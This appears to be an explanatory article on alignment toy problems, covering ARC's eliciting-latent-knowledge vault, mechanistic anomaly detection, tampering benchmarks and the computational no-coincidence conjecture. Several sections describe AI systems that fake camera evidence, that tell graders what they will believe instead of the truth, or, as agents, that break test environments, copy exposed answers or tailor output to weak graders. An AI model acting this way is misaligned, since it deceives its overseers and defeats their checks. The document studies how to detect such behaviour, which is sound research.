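# How toy problems for AI alignment get solved by unintended shortcuts

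## What alignment toy problems are for, and what counts as a shortcut

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many of its questions concern systems that nobody has built yet or that are too large for anyone to understand in detail, so researchers often study toy problems instead. A toy problem is a small, simplified problem whose solution should teach them something about a larger one. It might involve a logic circuit with a few dozen gates, a neural network trained on a made-up task, or an imaginary building with a camera inside.

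The designer of a toy problem normally expects a certain kind of reasoning that any solution would seem to need. In alignment, that reasoning often involves explaining how a system's internal structure produces its behavior, whether or not a human could read the explanation. A shortcut is a method that meets the stated success condition without the intended reasoning, and it may be fully within the rules. For example, someone who hopes for an explanation of how a network works may instead get a one-line statistical test that always gives the right answer. They then have to decide what, if anything, they have learned from the test.

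### Why theorists work on small cases

Much of this style of work comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on formal explanations of neural network behaviour. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and the breaker describes a situation in which the training might go wrong. The builder then says what the trained system ought to do in that situation, and the breaker looks for a bad system that the same training could just as well have produced. The builder can object that the situation makes no sense, but if the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

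The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues fear that methods which work on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning, so they look for methods that work regardless of how a model turns out to work internally. Simple cases are useful tests because an algorithm that works in the worst case must also work in them, and a person can check them quickly without waiting for experiments. One failure in a simple case is enough to reject an algorithm, but if the algorithm succeeds, the breaker usually needs to try a harder case.

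An obvious objection to toy problems is that trained networks look nothing like the tidy systems in them. In the main test case of Christiano and colleagues, the AI makes predictions with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. They concede that no real model would reason so neatly, but argue that a real model would probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound method to fail because a model happened to be simple. This is a reasonable defence of using simple cases to reject algorithms, but it gives no reason to trust an algorithm that passes them.

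Mathematicians work in much the same way. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay that grew out of conversations with Christiano, reproduces a passage in which Terence Tao describes how major problems tend to get solved. Someone solves a toy case with some method A, extends A to a few more cases, and eventually notices that A relies on a property P that all of those cases share. The next step is to look for cases without P.

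A toy problem can be useful even if it has no solution. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano imagines a magic box that takes a program for scoring strings of n bits and returns the string with the highest score, using only n times the compute needed to score one string. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations, so for n = 100 the box replaces about 10³⁰ evaluations with the equivalent of 100. Christiano asks whether anyone could use the box to build a safe AI that is about as capable as the unsafe one the box makes easy to build. He would welcome a proof that nobody can, because by understanding why the simple case fails, we would learn something about what a solution to the harder one must look like.

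### The vault

In the best-known toy problem in this tradition, Christiano and colleagues describe a building full of sensors and machinery, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's core is a predictor that takes a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video that the building's camera would record. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond where it is. Others let it be stolen and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond, and the predicted video can be identical in both cases.

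To predict the faked video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So one could train an add-on, a "reporter", to answer questions about what is really happening, using easy cases in which humans are sure of the answer. But that training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reads the answer off the predictor's internal state, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. As long as the people who label the easy cases make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers there, so training can't distinguish them. Their answers differ later, when the tampering is too clever for a human to notice.

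Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this worry. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, a training strategy that doesn't favor one fully capable system over another may produce a system that predicts the grader's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess, as the developers wanted. If the grader does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up predicting the grader. The first result establishes only a possibility, so it doesn't rule out strategies that favor the honest system on other grounds. The same reasoning applies to toy problems in general, because if two methods give the same output on every scored case, nobody can tell from the score which one took the intended route.

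One response is to look at why the model predicts a diamond. This leads to the two things that most of the toy problems ask for, which are an explanation and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). MAD means flagging cases where a model gives a normal-looking output for an unusual internal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, finding the explanation for the model's predictions on them, and checking whether the same explanation covers each new case. If the usual explanation is that light bounces off a stable lump of atoms, it does not cover a case where a thief swaps in a replica between two frames of video.

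Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) can be described slightly more exactly using a function f that assigns a number to each input, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond. On a set of training inputs, f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that already explain the variation in training, and how much comes from new ones. MAD is meant to detect abnormal handling of an input, whereas ordinary outlier detection checks whether the input is strange. These can give different results because a model can handle a strange input normally or an innocent-looking input abnormally.

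Made-up numbers can illustrate ARC's proposal for the simplest setting. Suppose the diamond looks safe in training for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90 per cent of cases), the vault stopped a thief (9.99 per cent), or someone fooled the camera (0.01 per cent). The designer does not know which reasons are bad, but is confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1 per cent of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 per cent of cases could therefore be the full set of good ones. The method flags a new case if its reason is missing from any such set. It flags camera tampering because the first two reasons already cover 99.99 per cent of cases, but it accepts a stopped thief because no set without that reason reaches 99.9 per cent.

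Producing the list of reasons for a trained network is harder than the arithmetic, and when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out this plan, it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. It is also unclear which reasons should count as unusual. If the training cases contain no attempted thefts, stopping a thief is a new reason for the diamond to look safe, so a detector could flag a clever defence along with the tampering. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. When the readings are genuine, their causes meet at the diamond, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately.

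ARC is still pursuing explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the 2026 version of the plan, which is to explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against the prediction. The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which also underlies ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. These goals include estimating a model's behaviour mechanistically from its weights.

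How small can a vault get? *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* contains one with four inputs or fewer. Let d be true if the diamond is there, and let hx and hy be true if someone has hacked camera x or camera y. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

x = d OR hx
y = d OR hy

The right answer to "is the diamond there?" is d. The tempting wrong answer is "x AND y", which simplifies to d OR (hx AND hy). It is wrong only when the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. If hacks are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, that happens in at most 1 case in 10,000, so a solver that just relies on the cameras would look almost perfect on random cases. Shrinking the toy problem further can remove the structure that made the larger problem solvable. For example, if one hack h controls both cameras, then x and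 y both equal d OR h. Since d and h play exactly the same role, the formulas give no way to tell the diamond from the hack.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond vault problem into thousands of short Python programs. Each program starts with a Diamond object in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has rigged the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out positive. The solver gets 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are successful fakes, and has to tell the fakes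 from programs where the diamond is still in the vault.

Their score is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. They warn that naive training may teach a model to predict whether all the measurements indicate a diamond. In every scored case they all do, so a model that had learned exactly that would score 0.5, and the scoring rule therefore prevents the most obvious shortcut from succeeding.

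### Where shortcuts arise

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual machine-learning definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For toy problems, it helps to separate whether a method solves the problem in the intended way from whether it would also work on the larger problem. One can often establish the first by reading the method, but the second may remain unknown for years.

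A small difference in how the data was made can be enough to create a shortcut, as an invented example shows. Suppose a designer makes 1,000 vault videos. In 500 the diamond is in place, and in the other 500 a thief has taken it and fed the camera a false picture. The solver also gets a model that predicts such videos, and is meant to work out from the model's internals why it predicts a diamond. But the designer rendered the tampered videos with a second program, whose output is slightly darker. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the untampered videos average 120 and the tampered ones 116, and brightness in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.

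A rule that marks every video darker than 118 as tampered gets about 994 of the 1,000 right, with an AUC of 0.9998, without looking inside the model. Hiding the tampered videos from the solver until the final test, as a MAD problem normally would, wouldn't help. Brightness in the honest videos stays close to 120, and a typical tampered video is five standard deviations below that, so a program trained only on honest videos would pass a test meant for something much harder by using ordinary outlier detection.

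The shortcut here is in the instances, the individual cases that make up the problem. The designer can remove it by rendering them all with the same program, after which the brightness rule does no better than chance.

The scoring rule can also allow a shortcut. Suppose the designer fixes the brightness but changes the mix to 950 honest videos and 50 tampered ones, and scores solvers by the share they get right. A program that always answers "honest" now scores 95 per cent, though its AUC would be 0.5. Scoring rules that check only a final answer have a related weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) deals with science benchmarks on which language models reach correct answers through search, enumeration or guessing instead of the reasoning that the questions target. Its remedy is a judge that looks at how the model got a correct answer.

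Shortcuts can also come from the solver's environment, meaning the computer, files and network access it runs with. If the designer leaves the list of tampered videos in a folder the solver can read, the solver can copy the answers even when the videos and the scoring rule have no flaws. This matters most when the solver is an AI agent that can run commands. As *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out, an agent built to find flaws in software can also find them in the test environment, and breaking the environment may be easier than doing the task.

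*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes a similar division for agents, which can obtain answers they were not meant to see, exploit the evaluation machinery, or tailor their output to a weak grader. It adds that a benchmark's validity can change over time, because a loophole that is out of reach for one year's agents may be easy for the next year's. Locating the shortcut matters because different shortcuts need different repairs, and moving an exposed answer file, for example, would not fix a shortcut based on brightness.

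### When a cheap solution is a discovery

A simple, unintended solution can still be a good one, because the intended route is only the designer's guess about what the problem requires. If a simple method would also work on the larger problem, the designer has learned that the larger problem is easier than it looked.

Tao's description suggests that we can tell whether a method is a shortcut by finding the property P it relies on and asking whether the larger problem has P too. The brightness rule relies on faked footage being darker than real footage, but a real thief's fake need not be darker. If the thief in the invented example instead played the camera an old recording in a loop, a short program could catch the loop by looking for frames whose random specks match exactly, because the specks a real camera produces practically never repeat. This program doesn't explain anything about the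 model either, but it relies on a fact about looped recordings that also holds in a real vault, so a guard could use it. It solves only part of the larger problem, because it would not catch a thief who holds up a painted diamond.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced this question with its own toy problems. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors watch the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because one glider has passed both. The task is to recognise new cases in which two separate gliders produce the same timing. ARC expected that training a classifier should work, because in such a small world there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator.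 That reason does not apply to a system that understands far more than its human judges. ARC thought a solution based on mechanistic anomaly detection was fairly likely to carry over to harder cases, but a solver who trained a classifier instead would meet the success condition without bringing ARC much closer to solving those cases.

Simple methods are still worth trying first. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* recommends starting with "potshots", crude algorithms aimed straight at the full problem, partly because the problem may be easy and partly because their failures show where the difficulty is. The essay also warns that a complicated machine learning algorithm often does well only because linear regression would have done well too. Similarly, a theorist's elaborate algorithm may succeed because a plain preference for the simplest answer already solves every example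 on the theorist's list. The theorist can't tell whether this has happened without trying the simple method.

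## Stating the problem: conjectures that a trivial checker satisfied

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The bet is hard to argue about because it doesn't define "phenomenon" or "explanation". *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) tries to replace it with a mathematical statement that is either true or false. ARC went through several drafts of this statement, and a few lines of code would have satisfied an early one without explaining anything.

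The idea behind the statement comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. According to Gowers, they believe this because they see no reason for the digits to be uneven, and unevenness without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence. His principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the expansion, a mathematician ought to be able to say something that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof.

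### Two drafts about ordinary circuits

ARC looked for coincidences in logic circuits. To test for reasons, it used a verifier V, an algorithm that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, extra text meant to point out the relevant structure in C. V has to run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC conjectured that for some V, every circuit with the coincidence has a reasonably short π that makes V accept, while 99 per cent of random circuits have no such π.

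In the first draft, the circuits took n bits and returned a single bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. For a truly random function with n = 10, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

But V can ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven inputs, and accept if it gets 1 every time. Every circuit that always outputs 1 passes. A random function passes with probability (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, which is below the conjecture's 1 per cent limit. The conjecture would be true, but ARC would learn nothing about explanations from it. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because V could reject 99.9 per cent of random functions with three more tests.

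This calculation assumes that random circuits behave like random functions, but the most natural kinds don't. In a circuit with many random layers, once two inputs produce the same values on every wire of one layer, their values stay identical in all later layers. More inputs merge this way as layers are added, so a deep enough circuit usually gives the same output for every input, and that output is often 1. If more than 1 per cent of random circuits always output 1, no verifier can meet both conditions, because it has to accept all of them. The draft was therefore trivially true for circuits that behave like random functions and could be trivially false for others.

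The next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that a circuit never outputs all zeros. A random function of this size would output all zeros on about 2ⁿ inputs. The seven-test verifier no longer worked, because testing a small sample of inputs couldn't detect the coincidence. When n = 100, a random function outputs all zeros on roughly one input in 10³⁰, so a verifier that tries a billion inputs will almost certainly find no all-zero output whether or not the coincidence holds.

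The draft did not account for circuits that ignore their input. A circuit that always returns the same string never outputs all zeros unless that string is all zeros, so the supposed coincidence is normal among these circuits.

### The reversible version

ARC's current version of the conjecture, stated below, uses reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one. Different inputs always give different outputs, so the whole circuit just rearranges the possible strings.

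For a reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, with inputs C and π, such that:

- for every C with P(C) true, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

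ARC thinks the exact distribution of random circuits matters little as long as they mix their inputs well, but it gives one for concreteness. The circuit has n² layers, and each layer sends the 3n wires at random into n gates with three inputs and three outputs. Each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. Some choices of gates make the problem trivial. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends all zeros to all zeros, so P(C) would never be true, and a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture.

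To see how outrageous P(C) is, treat C as a random shuffle of all the strings of 3n bits. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each one gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and these events are nearly independent. The probability that none of them happens is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2⁻ⁿ · 2²ⁿ) = exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this is about 1 in 10^455,000. A random circuit then has 60 wires and 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to build one. So if P(C) held only by chance, we would expect none of these circuits to have it.

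P(C) does hold for some circuits, though. For example, the circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The reason P(C) holds is easy to see here, and ARC conjectures that there is an identifiable reason whenever it holds.

### Why 99 per cent

A single input proves P(C) false if both it and its output end in n zeros. Showing that no such input exists is much harder. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit C that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. C flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So P(C) is true exactly when no input makes D output 1.

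If V had to be right about every circuit, it would provide short, checkable certificates that a circuit can never output 1. The claim that such certificates always exist is known as NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists think it is false, and so does ARC.

Strictly, a 100 per cent version can only apply to circuits for which P(C) is false, since V has to accept the others. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explained that it doesn't matter whether the 99 per cent version covers all random circuits or only those for which P(C) is false, provided that the share of random circuits with P tends to zero. If that share did not tend to zero, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and he thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

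Allowing V to be wrong about 1 per cent of random circuits makes its task much easier. V only has to detect, with help from π, something that distinguishes C from a typical random circuit and could make P(C) true, without deciding whether P(C) is true. For example, V could count the gates of each type and accept immediately if the mix is very unusual.

ARC also gives an example in which V has to accept circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The first n bits no longer matter, so there are only 2ⁿ cases to consider, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in zeros. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit that has P, but it can't distinguish those circuits from the others of this kind, so it has to accept whenever the first n bits are unchanged. About 63 per cent of the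 circuits it accepts this way lack P, which is allowed because such circuits are rare.

The 99% figure is used for convenience. ARC suspects that 1 − ε would work for any small ε, as long as V is allowed to run longer or use longer advice as ε shrinks.

### Counting triangles

ARC tried the principle on graphs before it turned to circuits. It could prove the result for graphs, but for what Hilton calls a relatively uninteresting reason.

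A random graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability p, where p is about 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and p = 1/100, there are about a million edges between each pair of groups. A triangle has one vertex from each group, so there are n³ = 10¹² possible triangles. Each is present with probability p³ = 10⁻⁶, so the graph has 10⁶ triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000.

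The coincidence is a graph with at least n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, for any ε above zero. Ignoring ε, that is about 10⁷ triangles here, roughly 4,500 standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, the ε would make such a count unlikely, for large n, in even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs.

A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles, so here V has to run in time proportional to the number of edges. The obvious way to count them is to take each edge between the first two groups and check the hundred or so neighbours that one of its endpoints has in the third group. This takes about 10⁸ steps for a graph with 3 million edges, which is too slow.

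A verifier can nevertheless do the job with some linear algebra. Let A be an n × n table that has a 1 for each edge between the first and second groups and a 0 elsewhere, and let B and C be the tables for the second and third groups and for the third and first. The number of triangles T is the sum of A_ij B_jk C_ki over all i, j and k, which is the trace tr(ABC). Now subtract the average p from every entry, to get centred tables A′, B′ and C′. Multiplying out gives

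T = n³p³ + three edge-count terms + three degree terms + tr(A′B′C′).

The first term is the expected million. The rest depends on the largest singular value of each centred table, which is the largest value of uᵀA′v over all vectors u and v of length 1. This value is large when some vertices in one group have far more edges than expected to some vertices in another. In a random graph it is about 2√(np), which is 20 here.

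Suppose it is at most 30 for all three tables. Then:

- An edge-count term is p²n times the surplus of edges between two groups. The surplus can be at most 30n = 300,000, and p²n = 1, so each of these terms is at most 300,000.
- A degree term comes from vertices with unusually many edges to both of the other groups. To get it, multiply each vertex's two surpluses, add up the products over one group, and multiply by p. The result is at most p(30√n)² = 90,000.
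- The last term, tr(A′B′C′), is at most 30 times the root-sum-of-squares sizes of B′ and C′. Each table has at most 1.3 million edges, so this comes to no more than about 39 million.

The total is about 41 million. Any graph with more triangles than that must have a singular value above 30 in at least one table. This holds even if the degrees are uneven, because large degree terms would also require a large singular value.

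The advice string can therefore be the two vectors u and v. V adds up u_i v_j over the edges, subtracts p times the sum of u's entries times the sum of v's entries, and accepts if the result is above 30. This takes one pass through the edge list. In almost all random graphs, no pair of vectors gives a result above 30, so V rejects any advice. Finding the vectors may take much longer than checking them, but V doesn't have to find them, because they are given as advice.

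At n = 10,000, the constants in the bounds raise the start of the guarantee from 10 million triangles to 41 million. The result applies only once n is large enough for the factor n^ε to outgrow these constants. In practice, many graphs near the threshold are easy too. For example, if 215 vertices in each group are all joined to one another, they form about 10⁷ triangles with less than 5 per cent of the usual number of edges, and the singular value is above 200.

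Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with k sides, in graphs whose k groups form a ring. The number of polygons is again the trace of a product of tables. They also extended it to permanents, which are like determinants without the minus signs. Computing a permanent exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. ARC still concluded that neither setting was rich enough for an interesting principle.

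The triangle proof shows one way a problem can lack richness, since every large excess has the same kind of reason and a single test finds it. Circuits offer much more variety. For example, a circuit can take five numbers k, p, q, a and b and check that p + q = 2k and that ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can be stated in terms of such circuits. So the reason for a coincidence in a circuit might be as deep as any theorem. Permanents appeared again in ARC's later work, when *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* studied how to estimate random permanents.

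### Could the current version be trivial too?

Neyman himself says that some clever verifier based on sampling might satisfy the reversible version as well, in which case ARC would want to revise it. The two conditions don't require π to describe the circuit's structure, or V to use such a description. Neyman thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A proof would therefore need close examination before anyone took it as support for Gowers's principle, whereas a refutation might well cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable.

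Sceptics who replied to the post doubted the principle itself. One pointed out that some mathematical patterns hold up to enormous numbers before they break, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be odd if no case combined the two. ARC answered that a reason need not be a proof. For example, mathematicians understand roughly why primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1, although their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, V doesn't have to treat π as a proof.

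The sceptic argued that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC agrees that brute facts exist, but it expects a reason only when luck can't account for the number of coincidences. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck, and those need no explanation. ARC chose P so that luck should produce no examples. This answers the objection about ordinary brute facts, but it doesn't show that every circuit with P has it for a short reason.

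The evidence on that point is thin. When ARC generated small random circuits that satisfy P, the structure responsible was obvious. For large circuits, ARC relies on the same intuition that the conjecture is meant to test.

Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be impossible to find. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from 2026, notes that most cryptographers believe that a strong form of obfuscation is possible, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. The conjecture could still hold for an obfuscated circuit, because the advice π could contain the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, and V could repeat the obfuscation and compare the result with the circuit. But someone who has only the finished circuit might never find that π. ARC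 hopes to avoid this problem in neural networks by watching their structure form during training.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how much the 99 per cent figure matters. De Bona starts with a verifier V that wrongly accepts at most 1 per cent of the circuits without P, and tries to turn it into a more accurate one. Each wrongly accepted circuit has a short certificate of the error, consisting of the advice that made V accept and an input that violates P. An efficient procedure can therefore translate any circuit C into another circuit f(C), for which P is false exactly when V wrongly accepts C. The new verifier runs V on both C and f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both.

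A circuit that has P is still accepted, because f(C) has P too. If V wrongly accepted C, it can still reject f(C), which also lacks P. Suppose it does so in at least a fraction δ of these cases. The error rate then falls from 1 per cent to at most (1 − δ) per cent, and after m rounds it is at most (1 − δ)^m per cent. With δ = 0.1, 22 rounds are enough to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate.

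The argument needs the extra assumption that suitable translations exist for which δ never falls below some fixed positive number. Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible but did not see why the assumption should be true. Another ARC researcher pointed out that if the resources required grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), one could make the error rate smaller than a single circuit's share of the total. The verifier would then never be wrong, which would again imply NP = coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

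Refuting the conjecture would be very hard, however. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, as long as the property P is rare. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Proving the conjecture may be impossible. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit satisfies P(C) by luck. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

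### A version for neural networks

Random reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks, which are what ARC wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed using networks with random weights instead. They first needed to avoid the problem with ARC's early circuits, which gave every input nearly the same output.

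Dunbar and Aaronson's result concerns the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. For two different inputs, let k be the correlation, over random choices of the weights, between the values they produce at a neuron. Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that k shrinks towards zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve.

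The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. One ReLU layer raises the correlation between two uncorrelated inputs from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. So a deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same size. The S-shaped function tanh avoids this problem because it averages zero, as does ReLU with its average subtracted.

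Their conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and a depth proportional to log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conditions on V are the same as before.

This coincidence is not rare in the printed version. Each output number is negative half the time, so a given input makes all n negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With only 2ⁿ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is one. If the outputs were independent, the chance that a network had none would be (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 37 per cent. V would have to accept all of those networks while accepting at most 1 per cent of networks overall, so the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC's version avoids this because it has 2²ⁿ relevant inputs, each with the same 2⁻ⁿ chance.

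One repair would be to look only at the first n/2 outputs. The expected number of hits would rise to 2^(n/2), and the chance of no hits would fall to about exp(−2^(n/2)), but this estimate relies on the outputs being almost independent. For reversible circuits of polynomial size, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson establish only polynomially small dependence for their networks, and they note that a stronger bound may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

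### What ARC did next

ARC formulated the reversible conjecture in 2023 and has since moved on to other problems, though it still holds the underlying belief. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former staff member, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. ARC used to allow that some logical facts might have to go unexplained.

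*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the work a more concrete target, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Sampling, which made the first draft of the conjecture trivial, is now the baseline. But in its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a model and using it to improve such an estimate. ARC describes good toy examples as a potential "huge win", and continued failure to find them as a serious warning sign.

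## Choosing what the solver must tell apart: prime numbers and the backdoor game

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires a usual and an unusual reason for the same behaviour, so anyone posing a toy version has to choose both. In the diamond vault, these are a safe diamond and a faked video, but nobody can write down the predictor that has to tell them apart. Number theory and cryptography provide pairs that can be written in a few lines.

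### Numbers that pass for prime

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Paul Christiano described his favourite hard case, which involves the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, it picks a random a below n and passes n if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. This is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and most composite numbers fail within a few tries, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

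The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. *Primes — Probably*, a chapter of a number theory textbook, runs this kind of test on several composite numbers that can pass it. Changing a reveals that 341 and 645 are composite, but 561 still passes. To see why, take a prime p that does not divide a. Then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560. So if a has no factor in common with 561, a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. The other values of a pass too, because if 3, say, divides a, it also divides a^561.

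According to the post, n passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. This is true only if we also require that no prime divides n twice. For example, 9 meets the post's condition because 2 divides 8, but it fails the test for a = 2 because 2⁹ = 512 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 9, instead of 2. A prime meets the condition because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it through what Christiano calls a bunch of favourable coincidences.

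There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. Someone who looked at 1,000 random numbers in that range that pass for every a would probably see only primes, and might conclude that the test detects primes. That mistake would do little harm until they used the test to search for something. Suppose they ask an AI for a prime below 1,000 whose digits add up to 12, and the AI treats "passes for every a" as the definition of a prime. No prime qualifies, because every number whose digits add up to 12 is a multiple of 3, so the AI will return the Carmichael number 561.

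Sensor tampering could work the same way. In Christiano's analogy, a number that passes the primality test is like a camera that shows happy people, and a Carmichael number is like a tampered camera.

Better tests can tell the two kinds of number apart. The Rabin-Miller test looks at the steps on the way to a^(n−1). For n = 561 and a = 2, it starts with 2³⁵ and squares it repeatedly to reach 2⁵⁶⁰. The remainders are

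263, 166, 67, 1, 1.

The final 1 is what a prime would give, but the 67 shows that 561 is composite. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and if 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares did so. 67 is also one more than a multiple of 33 and one less than a multiple of 17, which reveals the factorization 561 = 33 × 17. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to show that 561 is composite.

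The post also describes a randomised version of the AKS test, which compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ. When n is prime, it divides the coefficients of all the middle terms in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ. For example, (1 + X)⁵ has middle coefficients 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. With n = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The test keeps the number of terms manageable by setting X^r = 1 for some small r.

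### A test that mathematicians had to find

Christiano was looking for a function that can return 1 for two clearly different reasons, where nobody knows an efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input. He had no example, and primality was the closest he found. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and is enough to rule out sensor tampering.

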